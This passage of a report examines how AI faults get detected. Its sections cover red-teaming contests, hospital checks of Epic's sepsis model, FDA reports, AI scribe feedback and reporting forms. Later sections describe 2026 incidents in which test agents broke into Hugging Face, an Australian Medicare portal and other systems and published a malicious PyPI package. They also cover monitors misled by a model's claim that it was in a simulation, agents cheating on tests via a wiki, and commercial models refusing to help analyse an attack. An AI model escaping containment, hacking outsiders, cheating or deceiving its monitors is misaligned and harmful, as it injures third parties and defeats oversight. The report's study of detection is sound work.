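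Counting failed attempts can also make attacks look less dangerous than they are. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a 97% chance in 100. A single success against an agent with access to a company's payments could do more damage than thousands of wrong answers about Qatar. Competitions are therefore better evidence about what a determined attacker can do than about what happens to everyone else.

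### Who takes part, and for how long

People who volunteer to test AI differ from people who use it. DEF CON mostly attracts hackers, although the organizers flew in 220 students from 18 states for the 2023 event. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their questionnaire and still had half as many men as women. None of the people who expressed interest described themselves as very conservative. A study is most likely to overlook biases that mainly affect groups missing from it.

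Open enrollment helps only if the organizers keep the variety it brings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that any adult living in the United States could join. The 457 participants' tasks included making a meal planner give harmful advice and making a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers drew the team for their next event from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues report that this team still had a broad range of backgrounds, but the scoring rewarded skill at tasks the organizers had thought of, so someone who noticed a harm that was not on the list would have gained nothing by it.

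Some events have aims besides detection. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation partly as a way to make people aware of how AI can fail. An event can raise awareness without finding anything new, so attendance is weak evidence that it detected much.

Most of this testing happens over short periods. DEF CON's events lasted two or three days a year, and AI Village later planned a third edition online, according to its *Generative Red Team 3*. Singapore's challenge returned in 2026 but tested something else, so comparing the two challenges cannot show whether cultural bias has decreased. Developers release new models throughout the year, and a volunteer who finds a fault between events may have to report it separately to each affected company, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

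Competitions with regular funding are closer to continuous monitoring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes contests on hidden instructions that Gray Swan held in late 2025 and several times in 2026, most recently in August. By November, Reflection and other developers were sponsoring a three-week public bounty with large prizes. Paid outsiders can evidently keep testing for a year, but the money comes largely from the companies whose models they test. Those companies could stop paying, or pay only for the kinds of failure they want to hear about.

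### People and automated testing

None of these events appears to have compared participants with automated red-teaming on the same tasks, so they do not show how much people find that software would miss. Automation is attractive mainly because it could take fewer resources. IMDA found human red-teaming and grading very resource-intensive and is exploring ways to automate them, starting with benchmarks built from participants' prompts. Software could then repeat the same tests on every new model, in every language for which people had supplied examples.

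The events show where automation may need human help. Before the Singapore challenge, experts from each of the nine countries had to work out which stereotypes mattered there. The Chinese experts chose gender, national identity and geography, while the Malaysian experts chose race, religion and socioeconomic status. At DEF CON in 2024, McGregor and colleagues found automatic scoring without human judgments more confusing than useful. They thought the most valuable improvement they could make was to let participants label answers themselves. Today's models would probably score answers better, but people still have to tell them what counts as an insult in a particular place.

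## Hospitals that check the AI systems they use

A hospital that uses AI to predict an illness can check the predictions by seeing which patients become ill, whereas organizers of red-teaming events often need a panel to decide whether an answer was harmful. Hospitals are therefore the best-documented local deployers of AI, and probably among the best placed to catch a faulty model. However, their most thorough checks concern an older kind of AI that produces risk scores rather than text.

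### A sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it. The model regularly scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

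In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they compared its scores with the records of about 38,500 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, that means roughly:

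| Result | Hospitalizations |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, and the model raised an alert | 22 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 44 |
| Alert, but no sepsis | 159 |
| Neither | 775 |

Clinicians were already treating most of the 22 patients in time. Patients whom the model flagged and clinicians had missed made up only 7% of sepsis cases, or about 5 per 1,000 hospitalizations. Staff therefore received alerts about nearly 40 patients for each one the model might have helped.

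Epic had reported much better results. Its figures for the area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that Michigan's threshold was relatively low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would reduce the 159 false alerts but increase the 44 missed cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the gap in the area under the curve, because that measure takes every possible threshold into account.

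A better explanation is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise about sepsis to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

### Warnings that came after the doctors' own

The timing of a prediction matters as much as the definition of the illness. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and calculated the model's accuracy in three ways.

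| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff also ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed an order suggesting they suspected sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could partly reflect what a doctor already believed. Early predictions also rely on less data, which would make any model less accurate, so doctors' earlier suspicions probably don't account for the whole decline in accuracy.

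The same model, tested on the same hospital's records, therefore looks excellent or useless depending on which predictions the analyst counts. Judging the model required both ground truth and someone who recognized that a warning is of little use once the doctor has ordered the antibiotics.

### What nurses could notice

Nurses at Michigan had objected to the model before the validation appeared. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The university's first Covid-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier.

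Data from 24 hospitals support the nurses' impression. Between the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the additional alerts were correct. Some may have been correct, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

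Users detected the problem quickly and effectively. It helped that their employer could turn the alerts off without asking Epic. But nurses can only complain about alerts they receive. When the model misses a patient, no alert appears, so the nurse has no particular reason to think about the model. In the formula for expected reports, *d* is therefore high for false alerts and close to zero for missed cases. Finding the 44 missed cases per 1,000 hospitalizations required comparing the model's scores with records.

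### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals can train the new version on their own patients' data, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. These changes addressed published criticisms of the first version, though Epic may have had other reasons for making them.

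Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the old version at all four. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were this time about right. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases. Their results imply these approximate numbers per 1,000 visits:

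| Health system | Sepsis cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory, Georgia | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

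The ground truth has two other weaknesses. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so the results leave out patients whose sepsis nobody recognized. Alerts may also have prompted staff to order those tests and drugs, which would make the model's predictions look more accurate than they were. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

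The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Outside tests of the first version had varied even more, with areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This is a strong argument for local checking, because a model that works well on average in a central test could still fail in a particular hospital.

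Detection did not lead every hospital to change models. In August 2025, almost three years after the new version came out, 95 organizations were using it and more than 100 were still using the old one. Some of the organizations that kept the old version may have found that it worked acceptably for their patients, and others may never have checked.

### How many hospitals check

About 65% of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, whose researcher Paige Nong led the analysis. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals more often checked models that predicted inpatients' health than models used for billing or outpatient follow-up. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy,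 bias* quotes the researchers' suggestion that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative uses as lower risk.

Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to check their AI models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built the models themselves. Nong told the University of Minnesota that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. Poorer hospitals are therefore often the least able to test their models, even though they have the most reason to.

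The 2024 round of the survey showed progress, but mostly among hospitals that were already ahead. From 2023 to 2024, the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that had checked for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Among hospitals in larger systems, the share checking for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals it was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, so the gap grew from 22 to 35 percentage points.

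These answers are self-reported, so a hospital that repeated Michigan's study and one that briefly looked at a vendor's dashboard could both have answered yes.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model precisely, and money alone won't solve that. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and 80 develop sepsis. If a model catches a third of them, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 10 percentage points, compared with 2 points for Michigan's 2,552 cases. That is enough to recognize a bad model. But if 8 of the 80 patients belong to a minority group, the margin for that group is about 33 points, and the hospital can learn almost nothing about bias. To reduce that margin to 10 points, it would need ten years of data or the help of other hospitals. Small hospitals could cooperate as the four health systems did when they tested Epic's second version, with each analyzing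 its own patients and sharing only the results.

AI adoption is spreading to hospitals that seldom check the systems they use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Small rural hospitals with "critical access" status were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. The survey results cover which hospitals use these tools and where the tools come from, but not how many hospitals test them.

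### Reports to the regulator

When a medical device causes harm or malfunctions dangerously in the United States, its manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a public database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, just over one per device in 14 years.

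A system for identifying microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275) account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which the four largest product categories contain 776 reports, or 82%. They give a comparable figure of about 85% for other devices, so it is unclear whether reports on AI devices are more concentrated.

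The number of reports about a device doesn't show how dangerous it is. The database does not record how often people use each device, and a manufacturer may have many reports because it is diligent about filing them. Several complaints about the glucose monitor turned out to describe users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both said that it had failed to send emergency alerts.

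The reports are also incomplete. None gives the location of the event, 32% lack a date, and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. Two are classified as deaths, but nothing in the text of either indicates that the device was responsible.

The main weakness is that many AI faults are invisible in a single case, and better forms would not fix that. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns every patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If one patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because it implied a 20% chance of that. If only 30 of 100 such patients have the disease, the device is clearly wrong, but no individual patient's report would show this. A sepsis model could likewise miss two-thirds of cases without any single miss looking like a malfunction.

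### Doctors' comments on AI notes

The most common use of AI in American hospitals is now the AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used one. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that physicians in a large American hospital system submitted through a scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025.

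The physicians had used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467, or 0.93%. That is close to the 0.6% of turns that Google's developers rated, though the physicians were trained professionals reviewing medical records they were responsible for. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments.

After the researchers removed groups of comments unrelated to safety, 390 comments remained. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong names and doses. The second largest, 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine and apparently came mostly from one specialist. These comments show that the scribe made mistakes in sleep medicine, but not that it was worse there than in other areas.

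Dai and colleagues tried to correct for such imbalances by keeping at most ten comments per physician. This limit affected only five people but reduced the number of comments from 390 to 101, so those five must have written about 340 of the original comments, or 87%. A hospital that used these comments would be relying largely on five volunteers, and would lose most of its information if they changed jobs.

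The other physicians' silence is weak evidence that their notes were accurate, because a doctor can correct an error without reporting it. Those corrections could be more informative than the comments. Dai and colleagues, in their proposal for aggregated reporting, suggest that each report about a scribe include the scribe's text and the editing history along with the doctor's remarks. That would still leave out the 415 physicians who never commented. To learn from their corrections, a hospital would have to keep the editing history of every note, and many edits would reflect only a preference for different wording.

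Making feedback easier does not necessarily produce more criticism. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians used thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to rate 12.5% of 155,450 responses from an AI adviser. Of these ratings, 94.5% were positive, so clinicians marked only 0.7% of all responses as bad. This is only a rough comparison with the scribe because the tools and clinicians were different.

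A small number of comments can still be useful if someone follows them up. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another scribe, Hyperscribe, whose users submitted just over 100 comments in about three months. The project team linked every comment to an investigation. In one case, engineers changed the scribe's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. In another case, one patient's information had ended up in another patient's record, and the cause was unclear. A doctor could easily notice an error like this in a note but would need the developer to trace its cause.

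Scribes also weaken the advantage that let hospitals judge the sepsis model so well. If a scribe invents a diagnosis and a hurried doctor signs the note, the invented diagnosis becomes part of the medical record, and anyone who later uses that record to check another AI system will treat it as ground truth. A hospital could avoid this by comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the appointments, but that takes much more work than querying a database.

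### Companies without patient records

Most organizations that deploy general-purpose models are less able than Michigan to check them. A law firm that uses a chatbot to summarize contracts has no equivalent of a sepsis diagnosis to show which summaries were wrong a few days later. It may not discover a mistake until a lawsuit years afterward, if at all, and it probably has no statistician.

Such a firm can still have an expert check a random sample of answers. If the expert finds no serious faults in *n* answers, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious faults is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is close to 5%. Finding none in 300 answers would rule out a rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take 3,000 answers, or 250 hours of checking at five minutes per answer, and the firm would have to start again whenever the developer replaced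 the model. The calculation also assumes that the expert recognizes every serious fault.

The sampled answers at least come from the firm's real work, unlike the prompts in a red-teaming contest. Some firms also have records that serve as partial ground truth. A software company can see which AI-written changes it later had to undo, and a retailer can see which customers came back with a problem that a chatbot had supposedly solved.

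Hospitals can also act on what they find by restricting a system's use or changing suppliers, as Michigan did when it paused the alerts. But they cannot repair a general-purpose model, and they may be unable to examine it closely. An editorial published with the Michigan validation, and summarized by Fierce Healthcare, urged health systems to support data scientists who can test models locally. It also warned that more complex models might make local validation impossible, leaving developers responsible for publishing enough information for others to judge the models. Although the sepsis model was a comparatively simple formula with a single output, an independent validation took about three years to appear.

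## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of organizations that had not chosen to use them. Most of the agents were taking tests or doing research tasks for their developers, without all the safeguards of the public versions, and searched for answers in systems they were not supposed to enter. One victim detected the break-in itself, while several others learned of theirs weeks or months later from the company whose model was responsible.

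### The break-in that the victim noticed

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. Agents first acted inside its systems on 9 July 2026 and last acted there on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Detection took at most four and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise. The intruders had spread through several systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that nobody acted promptly on the first alerts.

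Hugging Face could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent ran on. It thought the model could have been either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open one with no restrictions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published its account on 16 July.

Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and that it had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its own side but did not yet know where it had led. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled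 them because the attacker had used them.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In Willison's timeline, the agents first gained indirect access to the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face. On 4 July their activity overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the weakness they had used, but the agents entered Hugging Face five days later.

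Safeguards on commercial models also slowed Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its systems. The company first tried leading models from other companies, which refused because they could not distinguish studying an attack from planning one. It finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers, but many smaller organizations would struggle to set one up during an emergency.

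### Break-ins that the developers found

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic started searching its own tests for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company found three incidents in which Claude had entered a real organization's systems, the earliest in April. It sent notices to all three organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published the report on 30 July.

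In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. The company had found it in August while gathering transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did during a run) for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained this incident. Before publishing the assessment, Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

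In one of the first three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials in the process, and Claude used them to enter that company's database.

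PyPI's systems removed the package without having to detect that an AI had made it. They stopped part of the harm without revealing who was behind it, as did the spam filters that caught most of the fake accounts on Reddit.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests, and Scientific American reports that it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. In one case, the agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer rejected it. However, the institute was the one that recognized the pattern, and it reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

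### Twelve weeks in Australia

In another case, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government about the break-in 12 weeks later.

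Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

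OpenAI is first known to have recorded the break-in about eight weeks into the 12-week period, and it told no one in Australia until near the end. Australia's prime minister said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and provide a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

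Nothing in Information Age's timeline suggests that Services Australia noticed the break-in before it read the email, even though its security center operates around the clock. The agent got in through a public reporting page without an account or password, so its requests may have looked much like those of other visitors. OpenAI also found no sign that the agent had deleted data or read patients' records, and with nothing missing or broken, staff had little reason to look for a break-in.

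### How often outsiders noticed

The table covers the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Meta has had a similar incident, according to Brangham and Norris's introduction to a PBS NewsHour interview. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| Incident | Who found it first | Time until then | When the developer told those affected |
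|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems, July | Hugging Face | At most 4.5 days | By 21 July, 12 days after it began |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Up to 55 days | 10 September, about 12 weeks after the event |
| Claude models in three organizations' systems, from April | Anthropic. Two organizations had noticed nothing; not publicly known for the third as of 30 July | Up to about three months | 27 July, though one could not be reached |
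| Claude's malicious package on PyPI (part of the row above) | PyPI, as malware | About an hour | By 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic | About seven months | By September |

Apparently only one of the four victims (Hugging Face, Services Australia and the two organizations that Anthropic reached) noticed its break-in. If these four were a random sample, the true share of victims who notice could be from 1% to 81%. But they are not a random sample, because the table cannot include break-ins that neither the victim nor the developer noticed.

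Still, the differences among the four make sense. Hugging Face is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, and the agents took thousands of actions inside its systems. Claude mostly got into its targets through basic faults such as weak passwords. Organizations that leave such faults unfixed are probably also less likely to monitor their traffic closely, so those that agents can enter most easily may be the least likely to catch them. Hospitals have the same problem when those that most need to test their models are the least able to.

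Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion into its systems also helped Anthropic and OpenAI discover at least five more incidents, none of which the known victims had reported. Anthropic began its search because of that case, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing old runs after it. OpenAI had noticed odd activity internally, so some of these searches might have happened anyway, but probably later and with less public pressure to disclose the results.

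### Why an outsider cannot easily identify the model

An organization's computer records may show which requests arrived, where they appeared to come from, which accounts an intruder used, and which files it copied or damaged. Only the developer has the AI agent's instructions and transcript and knows which model it used.

The speed and volume of an attack can suggest that an AI is carrying it out, as they did at Hugging Face. But a model directed by a criminal may leave the same traces as one that has strayed from a test. Network addresses can also mislead investigators. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents relayed some of their traffic through somebody else's account on another service, so tracing that traffic would first have led to another victim.

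Intent is even harder to judge from outside. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

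OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source by combining OpenAI's knowledge of which credentials its agents had obtained with Hugging Face's knowledge of which ones the intruder had used. They were able to do this because OpenAI happened to get in touch about those credentials. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, drafted by a coalition of more than 120 organizations, in which participating companies would disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of them.

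Developers have better evidence than users, but far too much of it for people to read. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Software picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed about 380 years to review the 9.2 million.

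A model's written reasoning can mislead AI reviewers, however. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But monitors that examined the model's written reasoning afterward missed the PyPI case, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true. Anthropic had also been too trusting in July, when it wrote that its models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

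### Volunteers who follow the agents' writing

Outsiders can trace agents more easily when the agents leave text behind. In early September, Reuters covered a report that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the report's data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names the agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class.

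OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki by 10 September, so volunteers were telling the public more than the company was. Nobody knows what share of incidents the volunteers catch or what share of their finds are real. Most finds consist of only a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote but usually can't tell who was running them. Matching phrases is also easy to defeat, since an agent could write differently next time and a prankster could imitate the old style. It also cannot detect an agent that takes data and writes nothing.

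### Hotlines for agents

Other agents may be able to detect harmful behavior that victims and volunteers cannot. In September, two hotlines opened where AI agents can report one another. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, built one. He announces it on his profile page, where he asks humans not to use it.

Сизов (2026), in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*, explains how the hotlines work. Many agents in restricted test environments can fetch web pages but cannot send email or fill in forms. To use Greenblatt's hotline, an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, where the hotline's server reads it. The other hotline is for agents with full internet access, which can submit a report with a one-line command and choose whether to make it public. Humans can also use this second hotline.

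Agents sometimes report misconduct unprompted. Сизов describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. After one found a loophole, cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely difficult problems in 27 minutes. But about a quarter of the agents opposed the cheaters. They checked the fake proofs, warned others and complained to the organizers, and they eventually outnumbered the cheaters 24 to 14. Agents that got no support filed their complaints through a tool for reporting software bugs. Most of the 100 apparently neither cheated nor opposed the cheating, so an agent's silence would be poor evidence that its colleagues were behaving well.

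A second agent's opinion may also help because an observer that has not spent hours pursuing the task seems better able to recognize that the systems involved are real. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly while the original had to raise the question itself.

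A hotline would probably not have helped in Anthropic's four incidents, because each involved an agent working alone, with no other agent to report it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group and left one another messages, so one of them could have reported the others, but only if it objected to what they were doing.

Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d'autres IA* (2026) raises concerns about abuse and about how mutual surveillance would affect cooperation between agents. False reports are a more basic problem. If agents had watched all 481 million runs that Anthropic searched, reported all seven bad ones, and wrongly reported one run in a million, they would have sent about 481 false reports, and only 1.4% of all reports would be true. The hotline's staff could not check the reports without transcripts, which only the developer has. They also could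 not easily tell whether a report came from an honest agent, a prankster, or a misbehaving agent trying to shift the blame.

Greenblatt's hotline also depends on a gap in containment. The agents on the German wiki used much the same gap when they exploited their permission to fetch pages to post messages. A developer that closes it to keep its agents from contacting outsiders will also cut off the hotline, unless it leaves the hotline's address open. An agent that reports another agent may also send confidential data to an outsider, which its developer could reasonably treat as another breach.

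## Channels for collecting and combining user reports

People who notice harmful model behavior have many places to report it, but few of those places compare one report with another. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and they covered different kinds of problem:

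| Form | What people can report | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Google | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC, a university center that coordinates software fixes | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
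| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, run by a non-profit research organization | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Almost anything, in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Most of these forms are for reporting vulnerabilities, which are roughly weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they would be useless to someone whose chatbot had encouraged a delusion. OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content. Google recognizes four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty program accepts only three.

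Long forms discourage people from reporting, but engineers need details that short forms leave out. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports need to include the model's version, how the person reached it and where the person was. Most forms ask only for the model's name. One of the missing details, the service through which people used the model, largely determined whether they saw any errors during Claude's 2025 routing fault.

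Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with other organizations, but the survey found little evidence that developers tell their competitors about flaws that probably affect them too. Warning a dozen organizations separately could take a researcher a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

### One form for many recipients

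Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website, to let people send one form to everyone concerned. The form has eight steps, beginning with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the report involves such material, the site stops the submission and explains which authorities to contact, because possessing it, even as evidence, can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

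The site uses the other two answers to classify the report as an incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, and to choose which questions appear next. The reporter names the affected system, and the site displays the developer's rules for it so that the reporter can more easily identify which one the model broke. The reporter then describes the problem and can add its severity, the people affected, steps to reproduce it, evidence and any plans to publish. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory.

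At the end, the reporter downloads a file in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. The site suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter chooses which ones should get the file. The site does not keep a copy, which protects reporters and prevents hackers from stealing a collection of unfixed flaws from the site.

FLARE-AI has been online as a demonstration since 1 July 2026, but at launch it could deliver reports to only a few organizations. One of its connections is to CERT/CC's reporting platform, where experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A similar effort followed in August, when the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a platform for sharing incidents and near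 misses across the industry, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Most of their 49 advisers were from North America and Europe, and the people who tested early versions were security researchers filing flaws they had already found. Ordinary users seldom give even one-click ratings, so they may be much less patient with the reporting process.

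### Looking for patterns

FLARE-AI delivers reports but leaves it to the recipients to look for patterns among them. Dai and colleagues propose a kind of system designed for that purpose, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has to meet three conditions:

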